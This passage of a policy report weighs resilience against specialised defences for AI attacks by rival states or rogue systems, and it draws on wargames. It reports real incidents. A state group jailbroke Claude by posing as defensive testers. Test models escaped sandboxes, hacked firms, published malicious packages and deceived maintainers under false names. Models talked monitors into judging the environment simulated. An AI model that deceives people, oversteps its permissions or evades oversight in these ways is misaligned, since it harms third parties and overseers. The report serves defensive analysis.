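# Resilience as a low-regret policy when the AI threat may come from a rival state or a rogue system

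## What is the choice, and what does the government not know?

Resilience is the ability of a society's systems to resist, absorb, recover from and adapt to shocks. In debates about artificial intelligence (AI) and national security, the word also refers to a policy of making power grids, hospitals, banks and communications harder to break and quicker to repair, before knowing who or what will try to break them. Supporters of the policy observe that a rival state could use AI as a weapon, or an AI system could escape human control and do damage on its own. A government can buy measures designed for either danger, but it has limited money and skilled people, and it does not know which danger will arrive. A hospital with its own power supply and offline copies of its records is better prepared for both.

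### The threats

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, treat rival states and uncontrolled AI systems as separate threats to national security, alongside terrorism.

A state threat is harm that a government uses AI to cause. Suppose a government is about to blockade an island. In the week before, its cyber command sets thousands of AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks by themselves) to attack the ports and power companies of a country that might come to the island's aid. The agents stop when the command tells them to. *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack* (Sulmeyer, 2026) argues that a shortage of human experts has so far been the main thing keeping cyberattacks from having effects on this scale, and that AI eases that shortage. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, has rehearsed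 a similar crisis with members of two US House committees. In its *Red Kraken* exercise, set during a confrontation over Taiwan in 2027, an AI agent trained on Chinese doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations played Beijing. The exercise shows what planners find plausible but doesn't estimate how likely such a crisis is.

Rogue AI is an AI system that acts outside anyone's control and against the interests of the people affected. Suppose a company tells an agent to keep a service running whatever happens. The agent copies itself onto rented servers, steals bank details to pay for more of them, and breaks into a utility whose engineers are trying to cut it off. Nobody ordered these actions or can stop them. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) cites research in which large models deceived their human overseers and showed some potential to copy themselves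 and evade oversight. These are ingredients of a rogue AI, but they are still some way short of a national emergency. The paper criticises defence planners for thinking only about human adversaries, whether states or not, because their doctrine does not cover a system that directs itself.

In the mixed case, a state and an uncontrolled AI are both involved. Suppose an intelligence service steals a foreign AI model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and let anyone with a copy run it. The service removes the safeguards and uses copies of the model to hack a rival's ministries. A month later the copies are attacking hospitals that nobody told them to attack, and the service cannot shut them down. Such a theft is realistic. Participants in a discussion that the Federation of American Scientists (2026) wrote up worried that security at leading AI companies lags behind the strategic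 value of the weights. A state could also lose control of its own AI while racing for superiority, as Hendrycks and colleagues describe. Just Security, an online journal of national security law, adds that agents ordered to hack real targets could go rogue and set off a military confrontation. The victim would then be right to blame both the state and the AI, but each calls for a different response. Retaliating against the state might harm the people who know most about how to stop the AI.

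### What counts as resilience

*International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) is a survey of the evidence whose advisers include nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations. It sorts resilience measures by what they do, and its examples for cyberattacks fit the two terms that matter most for the argument, hardening and recovery capacity. Hardening means measures a defender takes before an attack to make it less likely to succeed or spread. Recovery capacity is the means to restore essential services after an attack, an accident or a deliberate shutdown.

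| Function | Aim | Example against a cyberattack | Hardening or recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resist | Make a shock less likely or less severe | Asking users for a second proof of identity besides a password; finding and patching weak points | Hardening |
| Absorb | Keep critical functions going during the shock | Dividing a network into segments so that an intruder cannot roam; backup systems that carry on the essential work | Some of each |
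| Recover | Restore normal function | Rebuilding computers from backups stored offline | Recovery |
| Adapt | Reduce vulnerability to the next shock | Reporting incidents to a body that can pass on the lessons | Hardening, for next time |

The definition of recovery should include recovery from deliberate shutdown, because a government may want to switch off a data centre or part of a network to stop an attack, and it will hesitate if it does not know how to switch it back on.

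There is little evidence that any of these measures work against AI. Bengio and colleagues take their examples from older hazards and find little concrete research on how well most of the measures perform in an AI context, though procedures for responding to cyberattacks are among the more mature. They also give a reason why governments face this choice. The benefits of resilience spread across society, so any single owner of a power station or a network tends to spend too little on it.

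### The specialised alternatives

Against a rival state, the traditional alternative to resilience is deterrence. *Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, defines deterrence as imposing costs on an action to make it less attractive. Deterrence by punishment threatens retaliation, such as economic sanctions in response to an invasion, that would leave the attacker worse off even if the attack succeeded. For such a threat to work, the defender needs a red line that it can communicate and monitor, and the means and will to act when someone crosses it. The opponent also has to respond to costs and benefits. A rival government has cities, trade and leaders who want to stay in power, but a rogue AI may own nothing that a defender can find and threaten, and perhaps nobody knows what it would count as a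 cost.

The specialised work against rogue AI is alignment and control. Alignment research is meant to make the aims of AI systems match what people intend. Control research covers monitoring and shutdown methods that keep a system in check when its aims do not match. Both make it less likely that a system goes rogue, but they do not stop a hostile government whose AI obeys it.

Some policies fall on both sides of this division. Hendrycks and colleagues propose Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), under which rival powers threaten to sabotage each other's AI projects if one of them makes a bid for dominance. The threat is aimed at states, but Hendrycks and colleagues expect it to reduce the danger of rogue AI too, because a state deterred from racing is less likely to build a system hastily and lose control of it. MAIM would help much less once a rogue AI has spread beyond the project that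 produced it.

Deterrence theory covers resilience under the name "deterrence by denial". The Royal Australian Navy's *Deterrence by Denial* (2025), an annotated bibliography, dates the idea to 1960, when it meant the capability to deny an opponent "any gains from the move which is to be deterred". An attacker who expects to fail, or expects the damage to be repaired quickly, has less reason to attack. As Nye (2016) points out in *Deterrence and Dissuasion in Cyberspace*, denial works even when the defender cannot identify the attacker.

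It is less clear how far a government's defences will deter attackers. *Deterrence in cyberspace*, published on The Strategist, the Australian Strategic Policy Institute's commentary site, gives deterrence by denial a larger role against non-state attackers than against major states with sophisticated intelligence services. The Stimson Center (2025), a Washington think tank, finds that cyber strategies which rely mainly on defence and resilience to deter are proving inadequate, and wants governments to hold attackers accountable as well. These are serious objections to resilience as a deterrent, but weaker ones to resilience as protection, since backups exist for attacks that were not deterred. Protection still applies to a rogue AI, because even a system that does not weigh its chances of success, and so may not be deterred, has to get through the defences.

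### Two kinds of not knowing

People often run together two uncertainties that arise years apart.

The earlier one concerns planning. A government sets budgets long before any attack, without knowing whether it will face a rival's AI, a rogue AI, both or neither. *America Should Assume the Worst About AI* (Chorev and Predd, 2025) observes that national security leaders rarely get to choose their crises. The September 11 attacks reversed George W. Bush's plan to reduce American commitments abroad, and the invasion of Ukraine ended Joe Biden's hope of stable relations with Russia. Policymakers had foreseen many of the underlying trends but mostly had not planned for the worst forms they could take. AI presents the same difficulty, with less history to go on. In testimony to a US Senate subcommittee, published as *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, Mitre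 (2025) listed both a devastating first cyber strike and an AI that breaks out and acts independently, and asked for contingency plans for both a loss of control and a Chinese lead.

Decision theorists call this condition deep uncertainty, which means that the parties to a decision do not know, or cannot agree on, the odds of the possible futures. A government has no record of rogue AI attacks comparable to the record of past fires that insurers use to price fire cover, and experts who look at the same evidence disagree about how likely an attack is.

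The later uncertainty arises during the crisis, when a threat has arrived and officials do not know whose it is. Attribution, which means establishing who or what caused an attack, can be slow. Attackers hide behind chains of servers in several countries, work through proxies and plant false clues, and finding the right machine does not identify the person who gave the order. Nye recalls the theft of 76 million addresses from the bank JPMorgan Chase, which many people blamed on Russia until the US Justice Department identified a criminal gang. Nye also thinks that pessimists exaggerate the problem, because a defender can combine technical traces with other intelligence and often learns enough to act. That judgement is based on attacks with a human behind them, whereas with a rogue AI, investigators would have to consider that nobody gave an order.

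Mistakes at this stage are serious because the responses conflict. In *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025), analysts and current or former officials role-played such a crisis and wanted incompatible responses depending on whom they blamed.

The remedy for one uncertainty does not help with the other. Better forensics would help officials identify the attacker on the night of an attack, while research into how likely AI systems are to go rogue would help a finance ministry judge which attack to expect in five years. A planner can also split a budget between the two threats, but a president who has to decide whether to confront China or ask for its help cannot easily do half of each. Resilience is arguably useful under both uncertainties, but only if the government buys it at the planning stage, because nobody can build a reserve of spare transformers or a separate communications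 network in the week of the attack.

### The argument, step by step

The case for putting resilience first runs as follows.

1. A rival's AI and a rogue AI would attack many of the same targets, such as power, water, communications and the computers that run them. This is a claim of fact, and testing it means asking how much the two kinds of attack have in common.
2. A specialised policy fails if the government has guessed the wrong threat. The test in a crisis is what officials do when they cannot tell who is attacking. For spending in advance, it is whether some measures help against one threat and worsen the other, which would make a wrong guess more costly than wasted money.
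3. Defences of the shared targets work whoever or whatever is attacking. A measure with this property is cause-agnostic. Candidates have to earn the label one at a time, which means asking which protections for software, networks and AI developers work against both threats, and whether the capacity to recover pays off whatever the cause.
4. The government should therefore pay for these defences first. Here the tests are when resilience is the choice of least regret (regret being the loss compared with the policy that would have been best in the future that came about), how to test a policy when nobody can give the odds, and what could make resilience the wrong priority.

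The last step needs the most scrutiny because it does not follow from the other three. A measure can help against every threat but only a little against each. If alignment research could remove most of the danger from rogue AI, a government that spent the money on backup generators instead would have chosen the worse policy, even though generators help against more kinds of threat.

Published support for resilience also varies in strength. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls incident response and resilience necessary, particularly where prevention is difficult, but does not rank them against other measures. Jackson's *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (2026) recommends resilience as a hedge against several uncertainties, including accidents, misuse and AI systems that cause harm themselves. Frelinger and Mueller's *The AGI Rideout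 Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (2026) aims for the United States to avoid disaster whatever course advanced AI takes. However, it combines a more resilient AI industry with new ways to counter a rival's military AI, which are specialised to that threat.

The full claim comes from Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, which proposes a strategy centred on society-wide resilience to replace MAIM's threats of sabotage. Mazarr defines resilience broadly enough to include alignment and control, so the proposal contains some of the specialised work that a narrower definition would treat as an alternative to resilience. It also depends on a forecast that AI will advance in many uneven steps and that its dangers will accumulate as serious but separate incidents, some caused by hostile people and some by systems that are out of control. A society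 can absorb such incidents and learn from them. Mazarr concedes that the calm between the great powers could end if a single threshold appeared that made one side fear strategic defeat.

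## How much do an attack by a rival's AI and an attack by a rogue AI have in common?

The case for putting resilience first starts from the empirical claim that a rival's AI and a rogue AI would attack many of the same targets and so face the same defences. Until recently this was guesswork. Now there is a documented campaign in which a state's hackers left most of the work to an AI model. There has also been a series of accidents in which models under test broke into real organisations that nobody had told them to attack. These accidents are the closest recorded events to an attack by a rogue AI, though they fall short of one.

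### The cases

Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, detected the state campaign in mid-September 2025 and described it in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). It blamed a Chinese state-sponsored group, which had used the programming tool Claude Code to attack about 30 organisations. According to The Hacker News (2025), the targets included large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and some of the break-ins succeeded. The operators got round Claude's safeguards by telling it that it was doing defensive testing for a cybersecurity firm. Claude carried out 80 to 90% of the operation on its own, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss. Anthropic banned the operators' accounts.

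On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed an accident in which several of its models broke out of a sealed test environment and into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. Fortune (2026) reported that the models were trying to cheat on a cybersecurity benchmark. Later that summer, after reviewing 141,006 of its own test runs, Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that Claude models had entered the systems of three organisations. It later found a fourth case, from January 2026, in transcripts its first search had missed. All four Claude cases began as capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a practice machine and retrieve hidden information. The instructions told Claude that it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it connected.

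Meta confirmed on 5 August that one of its models had hacked another company during testing. In September Google confirmed that its Gemini models had got into three companies' servers in May, reportedly without retrieving any information (Kerns, 2026, *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry*). The same outside testing firm, Irregular, was involved in the Anthropic, Meta and Google cases, so they are less independent as evidence than they appear.

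For some hours, these models behaved much like a rogue AI. But *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) found no goals beyond the assigned task in its four cases, which covered seven runs of roughly 10 to 34 hours each. Claude did not try to hide what it was doing, and staff watching the runs could have ended them. A system that had its own goals and hid from its makers might behave quite differently, and there is no known case to study.

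### An intrusion, step by step

An intruder first has to find a flaw, and most of those the Claude models found were ordinary, such as weak passwords. One model scanned about 9,000 targets before finding a company whose web application displayed credentials on an exposed debugging page. Gemini guessed passwords in one of its three cases and found working credentials in a public repository in the other two, according to press reports collected by Willison (2026), a programmer who keeps a log of such accidents. OpenAI's models are the exception. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) reports that an OpenAI agent exploited a previously unknown vulnerability to reach the internet.

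States use both sorts of flaw, and can also buy unknown ones or save them for a war. A company that fixes a flaw closes it to both attackers, but the two may attack different companies. A spy agency usually chooses its victim and then looks for a way in, whereas the model that scanned 9,000 targets had failed to reach the target in its exercise and took what it could find.

Attackers often get in by persuading the target to run their code. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the agents used a malicious dataset, which executed when the company's own software processed it. Claude Mythos 5's exercise included instructions telling a fictional company's staff to install a software package that did not exist, so the model published a malicious package under that name on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. To do this it needed an account, which required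 an email address, which in turn required a phone number. It tried and failed to pay for a number, then found a free email service. The package stayed online for about an hour, and 15 real systems ran it.

An attacker can also get in by deceiving people. In tests that the UK's AI Security Institute ran from 25 to 28 July 2026, Mythos 5 tried to slip malicious code into an open-source project. It invented a second person to vouch for the code and sent the project's maintainers targeted emails under false names. When somebody warned publicly that the code was malware, it denied this. According to Willison, the attempts failed. Anthropic points out in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that the institute had given the model internet access on purpose. But the institute had not asked it to deceive strangers. Intelligence services have long used false identities in this way,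 and a maintainer who verifies the identity of whoever is making a request is protected against both an intelligence service and a rogue AI.

Once inside, an attacker wants credentials, the passwords and digital keys that people and machines use to prove who they are. The agents at Hugging Face collected keys to its cloud services and internal computer clusters. Mythos 5 took credentials from a security company's malware scanner, one of the 15 systems that ran the model's package, and used them to reach that company's database. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model*, a commentary on the Hugging Face case, concludes that the attack relied mainly on exposed credentials and that AI's involvement does not change the remedy. It identifies the "speed and autonomy of the operator", whether human or model, as the new element.

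An AI attacker's speed is clearest when it spreads through a network. The agents moved through several of Hugging Face's clusters over a weekend and left more than 17,000 recorded events. The company's engineers thought a human could have found and used the same weaknesses, but more slowly. A state that hands 80 or 90% of an operation to a model gains the same speed. At this step, the useful distinction is between AI attackers and the human hackers most organisations designed their defences against.

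The two kinds of attack are least alike in the damage they do. The Chinese group was spying, and a spy gains by leaving the victim's systems running. A state at war may want to shut them down at a time it chooses. In the tests, Claude Opus 4.7 did damage as a by-product of looking for its flag, when it downloaded a real company's user data in bulk and deleted records.

For the victim, the attacker's purpose may matter less than what depends on the machines attacked. Small Wars Journal's *The Gathering AI Storm and Challenge to Stability* (2026) describes the 2021 ransomware attack on the Colonial Pipeline, which hit accounting and billing systems but still disrupted the flow of oil to the US East Coast. Its author, George Franco, suspects that a key lapse was failing to prepare to shut down and restart by hand. That lapse would have done just as much harm if a rogue AI had sent the ransomware.

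The steps look so similar partly because Claude models did the work in both the Chinese campaign and Anthropic's accidents. In both, the models were also working from a false account of the situation, which the Chinese operators supplied deliberately and Anthropic supplied by mistake. In Anthropic's case, Mythos 5 then maintained the false account by explaining away signs that it was on the real internet. The two kinds of attack might have less in common if the state had its own hacking tools or the rogue AI were built differently.

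### How the people affected first explained the intrusions

Victims could not easily tell the two kinds of attack apart. When Hugging Face disclosed its break-in on 16 July, it knew that an autonomous agent had carried out the attack but not which model was behind it. It thought the model might be a commercial one with its safeguards bypassed or a freely downloadable one without safeguards, and it reported the attack to law enforcement. Five days later, OpenAI announced that its models were behind the attack, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

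RubyGems, the registry for the Ruby programming language, waited much longer for an explanation. In May 2026 a flood of suspicious packages forced it to suspend new accounts. A manager at the firm that secures the registry called this a "major malicious attack", and The Hacker News (2026) reported that nobody knew who was responsible. In September three researchers concluded that OpenAI's agents had very probably uploaded the packages. *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems* (Willison, 2026) sets out their evidence. Many of the packages had "oai" in their names or author details, and the code used tricks already seen in agents that OpenAI had acknowledged. Some of the packages were collecting public documents from British government websites, apparently for a research task. *OpenAI agents attacked RubyGems before the Hugging Face hack* (Constantin, 2026) gives the number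 of packages as 2,000 and reports OpenAI's reply that the tasks were benign.

Other victims had no explanation because they had noticed nothing. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach in July had not detected Claude's intrusions. In Australia, an OpenAI agent got into a Medicare statistics portal on 19 June and retrieved non-public data. Services Australia, which runs the portal, found out on 11 September, when staff opened an email that OpenAI had sent the day before to an inbox for tip-offs from the public (Information Age, *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, 2026). The agent had been assigned to research medical spending, so a model can hack a system without being told to.

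The developers' explanations also changed. In July Anthropic called its incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment, because Claude had apparently believed that the targets were part of the exercise. By September it had withdrawn that account and thought instead that Claude's reasoning had been biased towards treating the internet as a simulation, and that the models had pursued their tasks recklessly. Anthropic had the full transcripts and still needed six weeks to revise its view of the cause, so a victim with only server logs is unlikely to do better.

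People can also suspect an attack where there was none. Between 11 and 17 November 2026, outages hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the US National Security Agency (NSA), and a network fault at the Federal Aviation Administration caused the longest nationwide grounding of flights in 25 years. Passengers needed that network restored whatever the cause of the fault. The Associated Press reported that month, in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*, that the government and the companies had no evidence of a cyberattack or of any link between the failures. Microsoft ruled out AI as the cause of its own outage. AI may have played an indirect part, because organisations were hurrying to patch flaws that AI had found. Hurried patches can break things, and the director of national intelligence gave this as the cause of the NSA's outage.

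### Where the attackers differ

A government can threaten a rival government or offer it something. Nobody has reported trying threats on the models in these incidents, but Anthropic tested how the models responded to information by rerunning parts of the transcripts with altered evidence. When it added clues that the attack was unauthorised, Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often. Mythos 5 continued when the signs of a real target became clearer, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Hugging Face has since offered AI agents something like a bargain, perhaps half-jokingly. In a note in its public security file, it tells them where to find the benchmark they may be after, with "no need to hack us".

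Each of these models also had a company behind it, which courts and regulators could pressure. If a system escaped from its developer, there might be nobody to negotiate with.

At least in principle, someone can call off a state's attack. Anthropic could also stop the 2025 campaign by closing the group's accounts, because the group was using Anthropic's service. Closing accounts would not work against a state running a model on its own machines. Franco warns that Chinese models that anyone can download and run already have hacking abilities like those of Claude Mythos.

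In the tests, whether an attack stopped depended on the model and partly on luck. Google said that Gemini ended each intrusion once it determined that the company was real. An internal Anthropic model did the same, but it usually kept attacking when researchers reran it from earlier points. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to abort its task, failed, and then broke into outside systems. In a later simulation of the PyPI case, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. Those rates are high for a defender hoping that the models will stop by themselves.

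The attack's starting point makes a bigger difference to the defences. A foreign service normally has to break in from outside or recruit an insider. OpenAI's agents started on the company's own infrastructure and got out through a software proxy that was one of their few permitted routes to the internet. A more capable system could start with wider access. The Singapore Consensus on research priorities (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) warns that leading developers increasingly use AI to oversee other AI, including in safety evaluations. Such oversight can fail in ways that a firewall does not. Anthropic found that some of its new monitors, which read a model's written reasoning, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning persuaded them that the environment was simulated.

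States can also exploit an AI that their target already uses. In late October 2026 hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, and The Record reported in November that the FBI blamed North Korea. Futurism reported that month that Binance's investigators had described months of preparation, including sham job interviews and the hijacking of one of Binance's own AI tools. Ori Segal, a security executive, argued in The Jerusalem Post that the tool was the only new element in the theft and that the other steps needed no AI. This is a mixed case in a limited sense, because the tool had left its owner's control but the thieves were directing it. A company that limits what its own AI tools can do is therefore guarding against foreign thieves as well as malfunctions.

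A rogue AI might spread by copying itself, though the 2026 incidents offer only limited evidence of this danger. Anthropic reported in July that none of its models had tried to copy itself out of the test environment and that each had worked alone. OpenAI's agents cooperated by leaving messages for one another on an internal board and on disused public wikis, where they exchanged thousands over several weeks. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted by Willison, noted that agents in separate test environments had changed what other agents did by leaving instructions in a shared store of software packages. Green thinks this could develop into a worm, a program that spreads from machine to machine by itself. A state can also run many copies of a model, but they are under a single command. A rogue system still running somewhere could reinfect a network that engineers have just restored.

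States currently have far more physical resources than rogue AIs. A government can combine a cyberattack with drones, saboteurs or a blockade. Mythos 5 could not raise the money for a phone number, and OpenAI's agents ran their attack from a rented online workspace that somebody else had left open. But money is the easiest resource to steal through a network. A rogue AI that managed a theft on the scale of the Binance theft could rent computers and hire people, which would bring its resources much closer to those of a small state.

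### How far the premise holds

The evidence that the two kinds of attack share methods is stronger than the evidence that they share targets. The Chinese group targeted technology firms, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and governments. The models in the accidents reached an AI platform, software registries, a statistics portal and a company that shared its name with a fictional one. Neither list includes a power or water utility, the usual examples in arguments for resilience. A state would have reasons to attack a power grid in a war. A rogue AI might also attack one, or might avoid doing so because it needs electricity. A government that protected only its most important infrastructure would not have protected most of the organisations that the models entered.

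Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues now treat societal resilience as a separate branch of safety research, arguing that prevention has fallen short against both misuse and malfunction. Franco draws on both the Chinese campaign and the test accidents to argue for one programme of civil defence and hardening. Neither compares the attacks step by step, and doing so shows that how much they have in common depends on the kind of attack.

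| Kind of attack | Would the same defences serve against both? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Remote break-in through ordinary flaws and stolen credentials | Largely yes | Real cases involving a state's hackers and uncontrolled models |
| Malicious code spread through a public software registry | Largely yes | Real cases involving uncontrolled models; a state could use the same route |
| Shutdown of power, water or hospitals | Probably, for keeping services going and restoring them | No case among these incidents; inferred from older attacks and outages |
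| Attack that begins inside an AI developer | Only in part, because the system may already hold the access that a spy has to win | OpenAI's escape, on a small scale |
| Cyberattack combined with physical force | Only in part, because a state can destroy what a rogue AI could at present only switch off | Inferred from what governments command |
| Attack by a system that keeps copying itself | At first, but less so once the copies have spread | Early signs in OpenAI's agents |

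The premise is therefore sound for the kind of intrusion that has happened so far, which is also the kind a government can expect most often. It is weaker for the rarer cases that would do the most harm, such as a war or a system that nobody can shut down. The incidents may also make the premise look stronger than it is, because these models were pursuing tasks that people had set them, even when they deceived outsiders. A rogue AI that had its own aims, hid and waited would be harder to find, though a good intelligence service would be hard to find for the same reason.

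## What do officials do when they cannot tell who is attacking?

In July 2026 Hugging Face announced a break-in and learned only the following week whose AI was responsible. A government whose citizens were dying would be under pressure to act sooner. No government has yet faced that situation, so the evidence about what one would do comes from exercises. The closest match is Robot Insurgency, run at RAND, an American nonprofit that researches public policy. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of the exercise, which began in spring 2025.

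### How the exercise worked

Each run took two hours, and the players needed no preparation. They acted as the National Security Council's Principals Committee, the cabinet-level group that advises the US president in a security crisis, and a facilitator played the national security advisor. Of the 50 players, seven were current or former top officials, ten were current or former government staff, and 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. One run had 11 officials and no analysts, while another had one official and 11 analysts, nine of them junior.

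In turn 1, a cyberattack on autonomous vehicles, drones, robots and the computers that control water and power has killed 26 people in Los Angeles and caused disruption across the country. Intelligence agencies report similar attacks around the world. Nobody knows who is responsible. The players discuss whom to suspect, how to respond and how to prevent the next attack.

Turn 2 takes place a week later. Investigators have confirmed that AI agents carried out the attack and that nobody controls them. The agents have spread through networks worldwide and begun taking over factories. They do not communicate, and their motives are unknown. The players review their earlier advice and decide what to recommend now.

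RAND chose this ending to explore a loss of control, so every run had the same attacker. Players who wanted to confront China in turn 1 learned a week later that they had blamed the wrong attacker. The exercise did not test the opposite mistake, in which players want to work with China and later learn that it was responsible.

### Responses that exclude one another

In all four runs the players argued about who was behind the attack and whether China was involved. Their advice depended on the answer. The first two columns below follow Smith and colleagues, and the third is an inference about the consequences of a mistake.

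| Suspected attacker | Response the players favoured | Likely cost if the suspicion is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and move to pre-empt China elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait | A confrontation with a country whose help may be needed against the real attacker |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition, preferably with China in it | If China did it, the attacker has joined the coalition |
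| Rogue AI | Cooperate rapidly with China to lock down networks and stop the agents spreading | If China did it, the attacker gains time and learns about American networks |

A government cannot easily mobilise against China and cooperate with it at the same time. To lock down networks together, Washington and Beijing would have to tell each other which systems the agents had reached, and act on that information within days. Beijing would be reluctant to share it while American forces were moving towards the Taiwan Strait, because the same information would help an attacker. Doing one before the other is also risky, because mobilising may end the cooperation the government needs, and delaying mobilisation in order to cooperate may leave it too late to pre-empt an invasion.

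The players feared further attacks, and said that not knowing whether more were coming would push them towards aggressive responses and preventive measures, even disruptive ones.

*A Playbook for Winning the Cyber War* (Harding, 2025) describes more hesitation in three CSIS wargames about deadly cyberattacks on the United States. In one, an attack blacks out American cities in winter as Russia renews its war in Ukraine. One security firm blames the Russian government with high confidence, another blames activist hackers, and the National Security Agency has not reached a view. Some players wanted to accuse Russia at once. Others wanted to wait, and one complained that "we are not sure who to impose costs against". Yet when the organisers asked whether the country was at war with Russia, six of the ten players said yes.

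The China game suggests how officials might decide who is responsible when the evidence is weak. In the scenario, somebody has poisoned Chicago's water supply, and intelligence agencies suspect a group based in China, but with low confidence. China is also blockading Taiwan and has disrupted American military communications. Harding reports that these moves seemed to reduce the players' doubts about who was responsible, and nine of 11 said the country was at war. They were right to suspect China in this scenario, but if a rogue AI attacked during a crisis over Taiwan, officials could reason the same way and be wrong. None of the three games included an AI among the suspects.

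The players in the CSIS games also showed little interest in the attacker's intent, and when asked, most said it did not matter. RAND's players, however, wanted a way to tell an accident from an attack. That distinction would matter most in a mixed case, such as a Chinese military AI that had escaped its operators. Judging China by the results alone could then start a war over an accident that China also wanted to stop.

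### The options the players called no-regret

RAND's players also looked for responses that a government could make no matter who was behind the attack, which they called no-regret options. Such an option can still do damage if officials have misread the situation.

Hardening the cyberdefences of critical infrastructure and military assets, including command and communications systems, comes closest to being a low-regret policy. Once engineers have closed a security hole, neither China nor a rogue AI can use it. Doing this work during a crisis is dangerous, however. Hurried patches can break the systems they are supposed to protect. If the attacker is a rogue AI but Washington suspects China, Beijing might also mistake sudden work on American command systems for preparations for war. Hardening these systems in peacetime mostly avoids both problems.

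Isolating data centres that may be compromised is riskier. Cutting a data centre's connections would shut out any Chinese operators working through it and trap any copy of a rogue AI running there, although other copies may already have left. But the data centre may also hold a hospital's records, process a bank's payments or even run the defenders' own AI, which some players in every run expected to need against AI-enabled attacks. Isolating the wrong data centre could therefore do more harm than misidentifying the attacker.

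For robots, drones and autonomous vehicles, the players listed only plans to neutralise them, which do no harm until someone carries them out. In every run, players doubted whether the United States could shut down such machines on a wide scale. Some suggested building physical switches into them. A hostile state in control of a national system of switches could use it to stop ambulances, so the switches would need strong protection. In two runs, players discussed concerns about security and civil rights. Many of the machines may also come from abroad, so a shutdown could require help from foreign manufacturers. If some of those manufacturers are Chinese, their help would be hard to get once Washington had accused China.

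### What the players did not have

Many players thought current capabilities would be insufficient, and that an effective response might be nearly impossible if a rogue AI had spread this far. The table lists what they wished the government had built beforehand. The last column is a judgement about each measure, since the exercise tested none of them.

| Capability | Runs in which players raised it | Useful against |
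|---|---|---|
| Backup systems for finance, food, health care and other essentials | All four | Both threats |
| Rapid analysis of AI models and cyberattacks, including attribution | All four | Both threats |
| Targeted shutdown of robots, vehicles and control systems | All four | Both threats |
| Trusted communications | One | Both threats |
| A private channel to Beijing about rogue AI | All four | Mainly rogue AI |
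| Means to counterattack a rogue AI | All four | Rogue AI |
| Ways to deter other states from exploiting the crisis | Number not given | States |

Trusted communications deserve more attention than a single run suggests, because most of the other responses depend on them. In turn 2, players in every run wanted to coordinate with companies, allies and civil society. A rogue AI inside the telephone networks might be able to listen to their calls or cut them off. CSIS's China scenario includes a similar weakness. Chinese hackers disable about half of a military network, and American officers resort to messaging apps on their own phones. Officials would need a separate communications system whether the attacker was a rogue AI or a rival state.

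Real events also lend some support to the demand for rapid AI analysis. The players noted that most experts on AI models work for private companies, and thought the government might need a partnership with AI developers. SecurityBrief UK reported that when Hugging Face investigated a break-in at the company, safeguards on commercial AI models initially blocked its responders, while the intruder faced no such limits. An agreement giving trusted defenders advance access to suitable models would remove one source of delay.

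A counterattack based on a wrong attribution could do serious harm. The players' ideas ranged from isolating an infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics. If the attack really came from Chinese operators, using a pulse at home would add to the damage they had done, and using one abroad could widen the war.

The players also asked for written plans, including rules of engagement for a nonhuman opponent and messages to keep the public from panicking. They could not agree on what to ask the public to do. Some thought civilians might have to destroy dangerous machines themselves, but others objected that vigilantes could wreck equipment needed for the recovery.

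### How much weight the exercises can bear

These findings come from discussion notes that RAND's analysts later sorted into themes. Smith and colleagues do not count how many players held each view. Two thirds of the players were analysts, RAND invited many people because they worked on AI or were interested in it, and the team changed the scenario slightly between runs. Still, the findings reported for all four runs also apply to the one with only officials, so officials as well as analysts argued over whether to confront China or work with it.

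A larger limitation is that no run compared a hardened country with an unhardened one. The players took today's vulnerabilities as given, watched a disaster unfold and concluded that more resilience would have helped. Their opinion is informed, but the exercise did not measure how many lives or services resilience would have saved. The published design also includes no budget, so players could ask for backups, better forensics and shutdown switches without giving anything up. Their requests are therefore not evidence of which to buy first.

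RAND planned to address part of this by rerunning the scenario with rapid attribution or better protected infrastructure, but it does not appear to have published the results of either. The wider series has grown quickly. Girven, a member of the RAND team, reports that it included 52 runs of nine scenarios by October 2025 and describes its goal as preparedness rather than prediction.

Other exercises test parts of the same problem:

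- **A possible loss of control with signs of foreign interference.** In April 2025 the Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown* (2025) exercise gave players ambiguous intelligence about an accident at an AI company, then added hints that a foreign power was involved. This is close to the mixed case. One participant concluded that there was "no plan, no manual" for such events, but the published account does not report what the teams chose to do.
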